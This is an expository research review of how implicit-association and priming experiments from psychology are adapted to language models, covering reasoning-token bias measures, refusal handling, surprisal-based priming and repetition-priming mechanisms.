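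This evidence is weaker than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. It had just written "Julia" after "wedding" when it assigned the workshops, and a language model draws on its own earlier text. The pairing may therefore have influenced the decision even if the two have no common cause inside the model. Bai and colleagues also point out that the two tasks used much the same content. The link may disappear when the tasks are less closely matched, since *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that association scores did not predict altruistic behaviour across 24 models.

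### Sixty-four tokens for Steve, or 192

Word choice records the outcome of a model's processing, whereas the human IAT measures how long people take to respond. To get closer to the human test, Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, counted reasoning tokens. They expected a model to use more tokens when an instruction went against an association it had learned.

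Each prompt begins by listing all the words in four categories, such as eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words. In the association-compatible condition, the instruction that follows is to "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family". In the association-incompatible condition, it is to pair men with family and women with career. The model then has to put one name, such as "Steve", into one of the two categories.

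In Lee and Lai's example, the model used 64 reasoning tokens before answering "career" under the compatible instruction and 192 before answering "family" under the incompatible one. Both answers are correct, so scoring only the answers would have shown no difference.

Lee and Lai ran ten tests of this kind, based on ones Caliskan and colleagues had used. They gave the model each name or other group word in 20 different wordings under both instructions. The career test has 16 names, so it has 16 × 20 × 2 = 640 trials, and the ten tests together have 12,920. They ran all of these trials on each of three commercial models, and also ran two open models on their own computers. Every call was independent, so the model could not improve with practice or carry over a habit from one condition to the next, as people can.

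The table gives the effect sizes for seven of the tests. Each is the difference in average reasoning length between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of the lengths. Positive numbers mean longer reasoning on incompatible pairings.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
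| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Men and women, career and family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Men and women, mathematics and arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
| Men and women, science and arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
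| Mental and physical illness, temporary and permanent | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |

The clearest results came from OpenAI's o3-mini. Nine of its ten tests showed an effect, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26. On average, it used 53 percent more reasoning tokens for incompatible pairings. On the career test, for example, the average rose from about 70 tokens to 99. The effects in DeepSeek-R1 were smaller but mostly in the same direction.

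Like the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned for longer on incompatible pairings of flowers and weapons. Unlike them, it reasoned for longer on the compatible pairings in all three tests of gender and all three of race. Lee and Lai don't conclude from this that Claude associates women with careers more than with family, and Claude's reasoning suggests a different explanation.

### What else could make the reasoning longer?

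Claude often recognised the test. The term "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, which Lee and Lai give as 16.45 percent. It appeared seven times in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and never in the reasoning of the two open models they ran themselves. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning. In an automatic analysis of themes, the task's relevance to bias came up in 88 percent of Claude's reasoning and less than 4 percent of the other models'.

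Recognizing the test cannot by itself explain the reversal, because Claude named the test almost three times as often in the incompatible condition but reasoned longer in the compatible one. A more likely cause is that the compatible instruction requires repeating a stereotype, such as putting African American names with unpleasant words or women with family, and a model with strict safety training may deliberate about whether to do it. The results for flowers and weapons support this explanation, since those topics are not socially sensitive and Claude showed the ordinary effect. But Lee and Lai call safety mechanisms only the likely cause, and they did not test this by changing a model's safety training.

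The same deliberation probably affected o3-mini. Its reasoning on compatible pairings averaged 330 tokens in the first test of race, compared with 70 in the career test. Sorting "Jamel" by a stated rule should be no harder than sorting "Steve", so most of the 330 tokens must have been used for something other than sorting.

Another explanation is that the incompatible instruction sounds odd. In the human IAT, people learn which key to press, and nobody tells them that men are related to family. Lee and Lai's instruction does tell the model this, or that weapons are related to pleasant words, and the model may spend tokens checking that it has understood. The results fit this explanation well. Every model except Claude had its largest effect in the flower or weapon test, where the reversed rule sounds most like a mistake. The only test without an effect in o3-mini paired mental and physical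 illness with "temporary" and "permanent", and neither version of that rule sounds especially strange.

Oddness and association are hard to separate because a rule usually sounds odd when it goes against our associations. One way to separate them would be to copy the human test more closely, by telling the model to answer "1" for men's names and family words, and "2" for women's names and career words, so that the rule makes no claim about men. A neutral condition would also help, such as pairing men's and women's names with circles and squares. Without one, we cannot tell whether compatible pairings shorten the reasoning (facilitation) or incompatible ones lengthen it (interference).

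OpenAI's token reporting creates a smaller problem. All 12,920 counts for o3-mini were multiples of 64, which Lee and Lai attribute to rounding up. Counts of 60 and 70 tokens would be reported as 64 and 128, while counts of 10 and 60 would both be reported as 64. They argue that the rounding affects both conditions equally and that the effects are large. That is reasonable for the race tests, where the reasoning ran to several hundred tokens, but less reasonable for the career test, where the average difference of 29 tokens is under half of one rounding unit. In the instruments and weapons test, the compatible condition averaged 59 tokens, which is possible only if some trials had a count of zero. Part of the effect may therefore come from whether o3-mini reasoned at all rather than how long it reasoned. Rounding cannot explain the direction of the effect, which also appeared in models without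 this rounding, but it makes the 53 percent figure less precise than it looks.

### What happens when models refuse?

Claude refused 21 percent of the trials, gpt-oss-20b 19 percent and o3-mini 6 percent. Nearly all these refusals were in the three tests of race, where Claude refused 2,743 of 5,880 trials, or 47 percent. Since 84 percent of Claude's refusals came in the compatible condition, it must have refused roughly four in five of the compatible race trials and one in seven of the incompatible ones.

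Lee and Lai left refusals out of the main analysis because they were much longer than other responses. This prevents a difference in refusals from looking like a difference in association, but it creates a selection problem. Claude's average for compatible race trials comes from the roughly one-fifth of them that it did not refuse, and those may have had unusual names or wordings. Most of the incompatible trials remained, so the two averages no longer cover the same items.

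For o3-mini, 85 percent of refusals were in the incompatible condition, and including them raised the effect in the first race test from 0.72 to 0.82. For Claude, the paper reports practically the same effect sizes with and without refusals. This is puzzling, because adding many long responses mainly to one condition should have changed the effect sizes.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, offer a cleaner way to handle refusals. They first estimate the probability that a model gives a valid answer at all. Then, among valid answers only, they estimate how often the model follows the rule, and compare the two conditions:

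$$\Delta P = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid, compatible}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid, incompatible})$$

Suppose a model gets 98 percent of its valid answers right in both conditions but refuses 10 of 100 incompatible trials. Counting refusals as errors would give an accuracy of 98 percent in the compatible condition and about 88 percent in the incompatible one, an apparent interference of 10 percentage points. The two-stage method gives zero interference and counts the refusals separately.

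One association test used 960 trials with three models. On each trial, the model saw a word and chose between two pairings, such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". This avoids stating explicitly that men are related to family, though incompatible pairings such as "Male + Family" might still look unusual. Claude Sonnet-4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate on incompatible pairings for career and family, and 2.0 points less accurate for science and arts. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a difference of 1.7 points for career and family and almost none for science and arts. GPT-5 showed no reliable difference in either.

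Each condition had only 80 trials per model and topic, so 8.6 points is about seven words. All three models gave valid answers more than 98 percent of the time, so the experiment hardly tested the method's main advantage. Lee and Lai's race tests would be a better test, but even there the method could not show how Claude would have handled the items it refused.

The result for GPT-5 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that answers almost everything correctly may still need more reasoning for incompatible pairings, as o3-mini did for "Steve". A measure based on errors would miss this difference. People make few errors on the IAT, which is why psychologists rely mainly on response time.

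### Switching the reasoning on

If word choice reveals associations that a model would otherwise correct, giving it time to reason should lower the score. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on 15 of the stereotypes from Bai and colleagues, with 50 runs for each:

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
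|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Apsel and Jones report reductions of up to 91 percent. That matches the OpenAI result for race and guilt, where the score was 0.998 for GPT-4.1 and 0.094 for o3. These are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. The comparison within Claude is more convincing because only a setting changed. Claude's score for men, women and careers fell from 0.995 to 0.028.

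The result for Llama provides little evidence about reasoning. Llama has no reasoning setting, so Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to a prompt that also prohibited any additional text. The model therefore could not write out its steps, and for several stereotypes the scores with and without the added phrase are identical to three decimal places.

Reasoning did not always reduce bias. The score for age rose from 0.47 in GPT-4.1 to 0.75 in o3, but fell from 0.87 to 0.10 in Gemini. Claude's score for gender and power fell from 0.70 to −0.25, which indicates the opposite stereotype. A model that had only stopped relying on its associations should have scored near zero.

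A second experiment used words that are neutral in themselves but often appear next to positive or negative ones, such as "restore" next to "peace" and "cause" next to "damage". The models rated such words as about equally pleasant when asked directly, but overall they tended to pair "restore" with positive words and "cause" with negative ones. Reasoning did not reduce this tendency in any model.

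This suggests that reasoning does not weaken associations in general. In the models that changed, it probably let them apply what developers had taught them about stereotypes. Developers do not give models similar training about the word "cause". A low score with reasoning switched on is therefore poor evidence that the association has gone, because the association may be just as accessible as before but not decide the answer.

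### Indirect is not the same as automatic

Researchers who call these biases implicit can mean that the task measures them indirectly, or that the process behind a person's or model's answers is automatic (fast, low in effort and hard to control). The human IAT is meant to be implicit in both senses, because people have to answer as quickly as they can. The word-choice test is also indirect, but it has no time pressure. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), this test is called "implicit" partly because the model writes nothing beyond the word pairing. Bai and colleagues warn that measuring something indirectly does not show whether it is conscious.

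*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) checked whether people do the word-choice test automatically. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that arose in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento. Its word for money is "doekoe", where standard Dutch has "geld". Forty people saw six Straattaal words and their six standard equivalents. After each word, they wrote one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. Each person did this four times with different pairs of names and instructions.

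The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 tests every word followed the stereotype. Oldenhof and colleagues think this suggests deliberate category matching. Once people notice that half the words are Straattaal, they can apply one rule to the whole list without considering each word. Naming the two varieties in the instructions made no difference to the scores, presumably because people had already identified them.

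If people can get a high score deliberately, a high score doesn't prove that a model has an automatic association. But this doesn't show that models also match categories deliberately. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, close to the human average, but the models' choices varied more from word to word and prompt to prompt than people's did. Naming the varieties raised the models' scores by 0.36 on average, which suggests that they had not been applying a rule to the whole list. The models also ran with little or no reasoning.

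Oldenhof and colleagues also compared the indirect scores with direct ratings. In a separate group of 83 people, scores on an ordinary IAT correlated only weakly (0.19) with how strongly people said they linked Straattaal with migration. Across seven models, the correlation between word choice and ratings was 0.58. One interpretation is that both tasks draw on the same learned associations in a model, while people have partly separate automatic and deliberate responses. Differences in how much the models know about Straattaal could also produce this correlation, because a model that knows little about it will show weak associations on both tasks. Qwen3-30B, which had the lowest word-choice score, also gave weak or reversed ratings on most questions.

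Better evidence of automatic processing would come from varying how much a model can deliberate and how strongly it is told to avoid the association. Lee and Lai suggest strictly limiting reasoning tokens, as a counterpart to the time pressure in the human test. Claude Opus 4.1 comes closest to the expected pattern so far, with a strong stereotype when it had to answer at once and almost none when it could reason first. Separately, Oldenhof and colleagues found that an instruction could partly override stereotypical pairings, which became less frequent when models were told to answer as someone who uses Straattaal. An association that persisted despite a direct instruction to ignore it would more likely be automatic.

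Reasoning length is poorly suited to revealing what a model does not report, although it is the measure most like response time. A person's delay on the IAT may come from an association they never put into words. A model's reasoning tokens are themselves deliberation, so a higher count can show that a pairing required more deliberation, but not that an automatic process caused it.

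## Does a related word make a target more accessible to a model?

A related word usually makes a target more accessible to a language model, in the sense that the model gives the target a higher probability than it would after an unrelated word. The effect is largest when the rest of the text does little to constrain the next word, and it can reverse when the text already makes one word likely. Much of the recent research instead tests whether a model's associations predict how fast people respond.

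In people, priming is a difference between two response times. The equivalent in a model is a difference between two surprisals:

$$F = \text{surprisal}(T \mid U, C) - \text{surprisal}(T \mid R, C) = \log_2 \frac{P(T \mid R, C)}{P(T \mid U, C)}$$

Here $T$ is the target, $R$ and $U$ are the related and unrelated primes, and $C$ is the sentence around the target. Suppose a model completing "I want to become a" gives "pilot" a probability of 0.01 after the prime "table" and 0.04 after "airplane". The surprisal of "pilot" falls from 6.6 bits to 4.6, so the facilitation is 2 bits. A negative value means interference.

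Because facilitation depends on a ratio, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0004 also counts as 2 bits. A target that already has a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 1 bit, so unlikely targets can show more priming.

The measure also differs from lexical decision, where people respond to a target already on the screen. The model assigns a probability to a word it has not yet received, so facilitation in bits is closer to a change in what a person would guess next.

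### A prime in front of a sentence

*Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2020) reports an early systematic test. BERT is an older Google model that fills in a missing word from the text on both sides of it. Misra and colleagues took targets from the Semantic Priming Project, each with a related and an unrelated prime. They took sentences containing the target from short everyday stories, removed the target, and put a prime in front, as in "airplane. I wanted to become a ___".

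They also measured how strongly each sentence constrains the missing word, defined as the highest probability that BERT gives to any word in the gap without a prime, averaged over a small and a large version of the model. They sorted the sentences into ten levels of constraint and kept 2,112 sets of words that had a sentence at every level. For comparison, they added the sentence "the last word of this sentence is ___", which leaves the gap almost completely open.

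Both versions of BERT showed facilitation on average. It was by far the largest in the open sentence and shrank as constraint increased. Part of this decline is a ceiling effect, since a target with a probability of 0.8 can gain no more than 0.32 bits. But a ceiling can't explain why related primes often made the target less likely in highly constraining sentences.

In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated prime "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" was no longer among the five most likely words, so its probability was at most 0.03, which is more than 4 bits of interference. In a sentence about a young artist who spent many hours a day on something, the probability of "painting" fell from 0.79 after "champagne" to 0.10 after "drawing", because the model gave "drawing" itself 0.88.

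This kind of interference can occur even when the prime makes the target more accessible. Probabilities add up to 1, so the target's probability can fall if the prime helps a competitor more. Researchers could check for this by comparing the target with an unrelated control word. Suppose a prime lowers the probability of the target, "painting", from 0.40 to 0.20 and that of the control word, "working", from 0.04 to 0.01. "Painting" was ten times as likely as "working" and is now twenty times as likely, so the prime may have helped it.

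Facilitation also depended on the kind of relation. In the open sentence, synonyms (fury–anger), members of the same category (sofa–bed) and opposites (shallow–deep) produced much more facilitation than other related pairs, including words that form a phrase, such as "stomach" and "ache". Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, reported a similar pattern in GPT-3, a later model. "Lime" and "lemon" were more strongly connected than "sour" and "lemon", and overlap in meaning predicted the strength of such connections better in GPT-3 than in people.

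### Words that fit the topic but not the sentence

A word can also become more probable because it is related to something the text only implies. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, tested this with materials from three experiments on the N400, the brain response that is smaller when a word fits its context. Each sentence had a likely ending and two that made no sense:

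| Sentence | Likeliest word | Related misfit | Unrelated misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg will go to the park to walk her ___ | dog | tail | tyre |
| The commuter drove to work in her ___ | car | brakes | poetry |
| (after a mountain-biking crash) It's a good thing he was wearing his ___ | helmet | dirt | table |

People who fill in such gaps themselves offer neither misfit, yet "tail" produces a smaller N400 than "tyre". Michaelov and Bergen gave eight models the text before the gap and compared the surprisal of the two misfits. The related misfit had reliably lower surprisal in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and experiment. The exception was BERT in the commuter experiment, where the two kinds of misfit had nearly the same surprisal.

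This is an indirect form of priming, since the word "dog" never appears. The comparison is also less tightly controlled than Misra and colleagues' because it changes the target and keeps the sentence the same, so a difference in how common the two targets are could affect the result.

Psychologists disagree about whether the effect in people requires a process of association separate from prediction. Michaelov and Bergen argue that it does not, because their models only predict words and still show the effect. Their results show that a system trained only to predict can produce the effect. They are weaker evidence about how the effect arises, since a model may have learned to associate words internally to predict them.

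### Missing probabilities in a commercial model

This kind of experiment is harder on commercial models because companies often restrict access to the models' probabilities. Colombi and Strapparava (2025), in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, tried it on GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. They wrote sentences for 250 targets from the Semantic Priming Project and tested each sentence with a related and an unrelated prime. For the target "above", the model had to complete "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes" after either the related prime "below" or the unrelated prime "postage".

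OpenAI's system returned probabilities only for the model's answer and the 15 most likely alternatives. In about 40 percent of the 500 trials, the target was not among them, so its probability was missing. In the 127 pairs with both values, targets were significantly more probable after related primes. When Colombi and Strapparava estimated the missing values from the recorded ones, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

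They take this as a sign that priming is more fragile in the model than in people. But the values were missing because those targets were improbable, and neither analysis accounts for that. If a related prime raises a target's probability from 0.0001 to 0.02, the target may make the list only after that prime. An analysis of complete pairs would then drop one of the clearest cases of priming, and estimating the missing value from the observed ones would replace 0.0001 with a far higher number.

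A better analysis would treat each missing value as lower than anything on the list. Colombi and Strapparava recovered 298 values, of which 254 belong to complete pairs. The other 44 come from pairs with a value in only one condition. If most of those 44 came from the related condition, that would be evidence of priming.

Another problem is that Colombi and Strapparava pieced together targets of several tokens from the alternatives at successive positions. The probabilities of the alternatives for a second token depend on the first token the model actually wrote, so combining them with a different first token doesn't generally give the probability of the word.

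### Predicting people's priming is a different claim

A model's associations can predict how fast people respond to a target even if a related word does not change how the model processes that target. Similarly, surprisal can predict reading time although it is not the model's response time. A printed table of word associations could also predict human priming fairly well, even though it does no processing that a related word could change.

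In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) asked three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku) for the first three words they associated with each of about 12,000 words, repeating every request 100 times. They then built a network linking each word to its responses, with stronger links for more frequent responses, and simulated spreading activation on it.

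The simulation gives the prime some initial activation. At each step, every active word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the strength of the links. If "doctor" starts with 100 units and has links of strength 30 to "nurse" and 20 to "hospital", then after one step "doctor" has 50 units, "nurse" 30 and "hospital" 20. After a set number of steps, the simulation records how much activation has reached the target, correcting for words that have many links.

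Abramski and colleagues compared activation in the networks with human response times for 50 targets, each with a related and an unrelated prime. Responses were faster when activation was higher, with correlations between −0.61 and −0.66 for the three models. The correlation was similar (−0.63) for a network built from human associations.

This test was fairly easy to pass. The 50 targets seem to be among those with the largest priming effects in the data, since even the smallest effect is about 0.68 standard deviations. With effects this large, a predictor that only marks whether each pair is related has a correlation of about 0.75 in absolute value with the same response times, which is better than any of the networks. The result shows that the networks can tell related pairs from unrelated ones, but not that they capture how strongly each pair primes people.

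*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) used the same simulation to study bias, for example by comparing how much activation reaches "doctor" from "man" and from "woman". In both papers, the language model only supplied the associations, and a separate program spread the activation. If activation flows from "doctor" to "nurse", it does so because the model wrote words that connect the two. The simulation can't show whether reading "doctor" changes how the model processes "nurse".

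Kinney (2025), in *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, measured the distance between prime and target as the smallest number of links between them in a network of related words. To build the networks, Kinney gave two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 a list of 4,988 words and asked them, for each word, which of the others were related to it. Kinney varied the settings to produce 32 networks and compared each with 423,889 human responses from the Semantic Priming Project. For every network, people responded more slowly when the path from prime to target was longer.

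The smaller Gemini produced the better networks for this purpose, even though about 25 percent of the links it proposed involved words not on the list, compared with 6 percent for the larger one. Its networks were denser, and nearly all of them connected every word to every other. Kinney suggests that people may also form associations quickly and loosely. A more mundane explanation is word frequency. Common words probably have more links and so shorter paths to other words, and people recognise common words faster whatever comes before them. Kinney's analysis accounted for differences between people and for practice, but not for the target word's frequency.

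A target's length and frequency can predict human response times much better than its similarity to the prime. Meghdadi and colleagues put similarities from language models into the memory model ACT-R. Its predictions correlated with human response times at 0.48 when it used only the target's length and frequency, and at about 0.2 when it used only similarity. Combining all three raised the correlation to at most 0.51. Similarity from newer language models did no better than similarity from BERT.

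Such results also provide little evidence about priming in the model itself, because their method took each vector from a word on its own. The model never processed the target after the prime, so the prime could not affect how it processed the target.

Surprisal is more closely tied to the model's own processing, because the model has to read the context to produce it. *Strong Prediction* reports that surprisal from GPT-3 explained more of the variation in people's N400 responses than the similarity between a word's vector and its context did. This is still a finding about people, so to connect human priming with priming in the model, researchers would need to measure facilitation for the same triples in both, in milliseconds for people and in bits for the model, and test whether the pairs that prime people most also prime the model most.

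### What else could raise the target's probability?

The easiest way to control for frequency is to use the same target after the related and unrelated primes, as Misra and colleagues did. The primes should also be comparable, as they largely are in the Semantic Priming Project, where the unrelated pairs are reshuffled related pairs. Even with these controls, priming can facilitate a rare target more than a common one, so comparisons between kinds of relation should use targets of similar probability.

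A model may split a target word into several tokens, in which case facilitation has to be calculated from their total surprisal. If a two-token target has surprisals of 9 and 1 bits after an unrelated prime and 6 and 1 bits after a related one, the total falls from 10 bits to 7, so the facilitation is 3 bits. Misra and colleagues avoided the issue by using only targets that are single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, which left out some rarer words.

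A prime and a target can also share a token. In French, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "aspirine" into "aspir" and "ine", and "morphine" into "morph" and "ine". In *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025) studied such pairs in 17 languages. Sharing a token made GPT-4o and Llama 3 treat words as more alike than their meanings warranted. For example, GPT-4o's relatedness ratings correlated at 0.22 with an independent measure of similarity in meaning for pairs that shared no token, but at only 0.05 for pairs that did.

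The obvious remedy is to leave out pairs that share a token. This would remove almost no English pairs, since only one or two of the 2,000 that Haslett and colleagues examined shared one, but in the other languages about 12 percent of related pairs shared a GPT-4o token. Humans also responded faster to a target that ended in the same token as the prime, more so than other shared endings would explain. A model and a person could therefore both show priming for "aspirine" and "morphine" partly because of the spelling. Repeated words also affect models, as do repeated sentence structures (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026, *Patterns of Priming in Production*), so a test of meaning has to keep both kinds of repetition the same across conditions.

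Co-occurrence is harder to remove, because models learn from which words appear together. If "ache" appears near "stomach" 16 times as often as it does near "table", a program that only counted co-occurrences would show log₂(16), or 4 bits, of facilitation. For models with public training data, researchers could calculate this figure for each pair and test whether the model's facilitation exceeds it. The strong effects of synonyms in BERT suggest that familiar phrases are not the only cause, but Misra and colleagues point out that synonyms may simply appear together often. The Semantic Priming Project's word lists have been public since 2013, so recent models may have been trained on text that puts its primes and targets side by side, a problem that new pairs would avoid.

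Lastly, a priming test needs a neutral condition for the same reason as an association test does. A neutral prime, $N$, splits the facilitation into two parts (leaving out the sentence $C$, which stays the same):

$$F = \log_2 \frac{P(T \mid R)}{P(T \mid N)} + \log_2 \frac{P(T \mid N)}{P(T \mid U)}$$

If "pilot" has a probability of 0.02 after a neutral prime, then 1 of the 2 bits in the earlier example comes from "airplane" raising that probability and the other from "table" lowering it. If the neutral probability were 0.04, "airplane" would have had no effect.

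Misra and colleagues used the sentence with no prime as this kind of baseline. When they counted only cases where the related word made the target more probable than both the unrelated word and no prime did, the share of cases with priming fell considerably. For the smaller BERT with single-word primes, it was below half at the three highest of the ten levels of constraint. This baseline is not quite neutral, because the primed sentences begin with a stray word and a full stop, which is unusual and could lower the probability of any sensible continuation. The average over many randomly chosen primes would be a better baseline, since it keeps the odd format and varies only the word.

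## Is priming in a model activation, copying or learning?

Activation, copying and learning probably all contribute to priming, in proportions that depend on what the prompt repeats. When the prompt contains the same word several times, most of a base model's gain depends on the answers already in the prompt. When only the structure of a sentence repeats, there may be no words to copy. Unusual structures then tend to prime more strongly than common ones, as they would if the model were learning from its errors.

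Suppose a model has classified "tiger" as living, has gone on to other words, and then meets "tiger" again. It now gives "living" a higher probability. On the activation account, the first encounter left the idea of a tiger active. On the copying account, the model finds the earlier "tiger" in the prompt and repeats the word that came after it. On the learning account, the model has adjusted its expectations, and has adjusted them more if its earlier prediction was poor. The accounts make different predictions:

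| Account | Prime further away | Earlier answers missing | Unusual prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | effect fades | effect survives | no extra effect |
| Copying | little change | effect disappears | no extra effect |
| Learning | effect mostly lasts | effect shrinks | larger effect |

Activation cannot mean quite the same thing in a transformer as in a theory of human memory, where it fades with time. The vectors for earlier tokens in a prompt do not change, and later tokens use them through components called attention heads. An effect can fade only if later tokens use the earlier ones less. Copying has a better-known mechanism, in which some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

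Even plain repetition seems to have more than one source. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared the loops a model falls into when continuing ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt. Some attention heads contributed to both, but one head stayed active throughout the induced repetition and faded after the second cycle of the ordinary loops. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) describes individual neurons that also help to produce repetition. In Gemma-2B, a small model, these neurons cluster partly in the same layers as the induction heads.

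### The same noun, four times

The most direct test of repetition priming is Ren and Wang's *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026). They asked 15 models to classify each noun in a list as living or nonliving, leaving the earlier answers in the prompt. The models, seven base and eight instruct, came from five families and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half of the 182 target nouns were living things, such as "salmon", and half were nonliving, such as "hammer". Each target appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other nouns between consecutive appearances (the lag).

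Their measure is the log-probability margin, which is the log-odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one, as in the time-to-decision experiments, but taken from the model's final output. Priming is the margin at a later exposure minus the margin at the first. Suppose a model gives "living" a probability of 0.60 and "nonliving" 0.20 when it first sees "tiger", and 0.98 and 0.002 the fourth time. With natural logarithms, the margin rises from 1.1 to 6.2, so priming is 5.1.

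The table shows the change from the first exposure to the fourth, averaged over the lags.

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 5.18 | 3.78 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 5.59 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 5.52 | 2.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 5.32 | −4.14 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.04 | 3.21 |
| Mistral, 7B | 5.34 | −1.63 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.89 | 2.05 |
| Phi-4, 14B | – | 3.80 |

The margin rose by between 5.04 and 6.89 in every base model, and the lag made no reliable difference. In six of the eight instruct models, the margin fell as the lag grew (five after a correction for the number of tests). Two instruct models showed interference on average, meaning that the margin shrank, but they may still have answered correctly. For example, if a margin falls from 10 to 6, the right answer is still about 400 times as probable as the wrong one.

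Within the Qwen family, the gain in instruct models shrank as the models got larger and eventually became a loss, while the gain in base models hardly changed. Size alone cannot explain this, because Phi-4 is as large as the biggest Qwen model and gained more than any other instruct model.

Ren and Wang also tested 40 people, on ten of the nouns. Their average response time fell from 648 ms at the first exposure to 539 ms at the fourth, and accuracy rose from 92.3 to 97.1 percent. The speed-up shrank with lag, as in most instruct models, but never became a slowdown. Part of the 109 ms drop probably came from practice with the keys, because the researchers could not clear a person's memory of the task before each new target the way they could clear a model's prompt.

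A second experiment used sentences with a missing last word, such as "James had to see his doctor about his". The target, "rash", is one of many plausible endings. Each of the 21 targets completed four different sentences. By the fourth sentence, the target's log probability had risen by 2.11 to 4.12 in base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in instruct models. Lag again affected only the instruct models. In a similar task, people produced the target 11.2 percent of the time without having seen it and 41.7 percent of the time after three exposures.

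### How much of the gain was copied?

To test whether the priming effect depended on the earlier answers, Ren and Wang replaced every answer in the classification prompt with three dots but kept the repeated nouns. The average effect in base models fell to 0.70, about 15 percent of its former size. In seven of the eight instruct models, the effect became negative, between −1.26 and −4.84. The exception, the largest Qwen model, showed facilitation at short lags and interference at long ones.

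So about 85 percent of the effect in base models depended on answers in the prompt. Copying accounts for at most that share, because the answers also show the model how to do the task. At its first exposure, a target was the first noun in a cleared prompt, so the model had only the instruction. By the fourth exposure, the prompt contained at least six worked examples. A model that had become better at sorting nouns in general would improve even on a new noun. Comparing each repeated noun with a new one at the same point in the prompt would have separated copying from this general improvement.

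Another of their tests comes close to this comparison. They had the models classify 20 nouns several times with the arbitrary labels A and B, then swapped the labels. After eight warm-up trials, the models classified the 20 old nouns and 20 new ones under the new rule. A model that only copied would do worse on the old nouns, since the earlier answer beside each one was now wrong. All seven base models instead did better on the old nouns than on the new ones, though the difference was significant for only three. No instruct model did significantly better on the old nouns.

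The figures for the base version of Llama 3 allow a rough division of the gain. Its margin rose by 6.91, from 0.98 at the start to 7.89 after three exposures. After the swap, the margin was 4.02 for new nouns and 5.02 for old ones.

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice at the task | 4.02 − 0.98 | 3.04 | 44% |
| Benefit for the noun that survives the swap | 5.02 − 4.02 | 1.00 | 14% |
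| Benefit lost in the swap | 7.89 − 5.02 | 2.87 | 42% |

Only the last part could come from copying, and it probably overstates copying, since the swap may also have made the model worse at the task in general. The division assumes that practice helped as much after the swap as before, and it comes from one model and 40 nouns. Still, it suggests that copied answers account for less than half of the gain in this model, and that a small part of the gain is specific to the noun.

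That small part need not be activation. If "tiger" and "salmon" both had the label A before the swap, the model can group them and give both the new label. The earlier answers would then help through their meaning, without the model copying them.

Ren and Wang also looked for the attention heads responsible for priming. They ranked heads by how well their attention to earlier appearances of a noun predicted the priming for that noun, then disabled the top ten. This reduced the effect by more than 60 percent in two base models, from 6.89 to 2.62 in Llama 3 and from 5.52 to 1.84 in Qwen 2.5. Disabling ten random heads left it at 6.12 and 5.21. Attention to earlier appearances therefore causes much of the effect in these models. The heads may or may not be copying answers, because a head that attends to an earlier "tiger" could pick up either the answer or information about tigers.

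The same procedure reduced the effect only slightly in the instruct versions, from 2.05 to 1.97 and from 2.31 to 2.14. Other heads could still matter in these models, because attention to earlier appearances barely predicted priming (all correlations were below 0.12), and the ten heads the ranking picked may therefore have been close to a random choice.

### "Automatic" and "controlled"

Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and that instruct models process them in a controlled way. They take the terms from psychology, where automatic processing is hard to disrupt and controlled processing depends on context.

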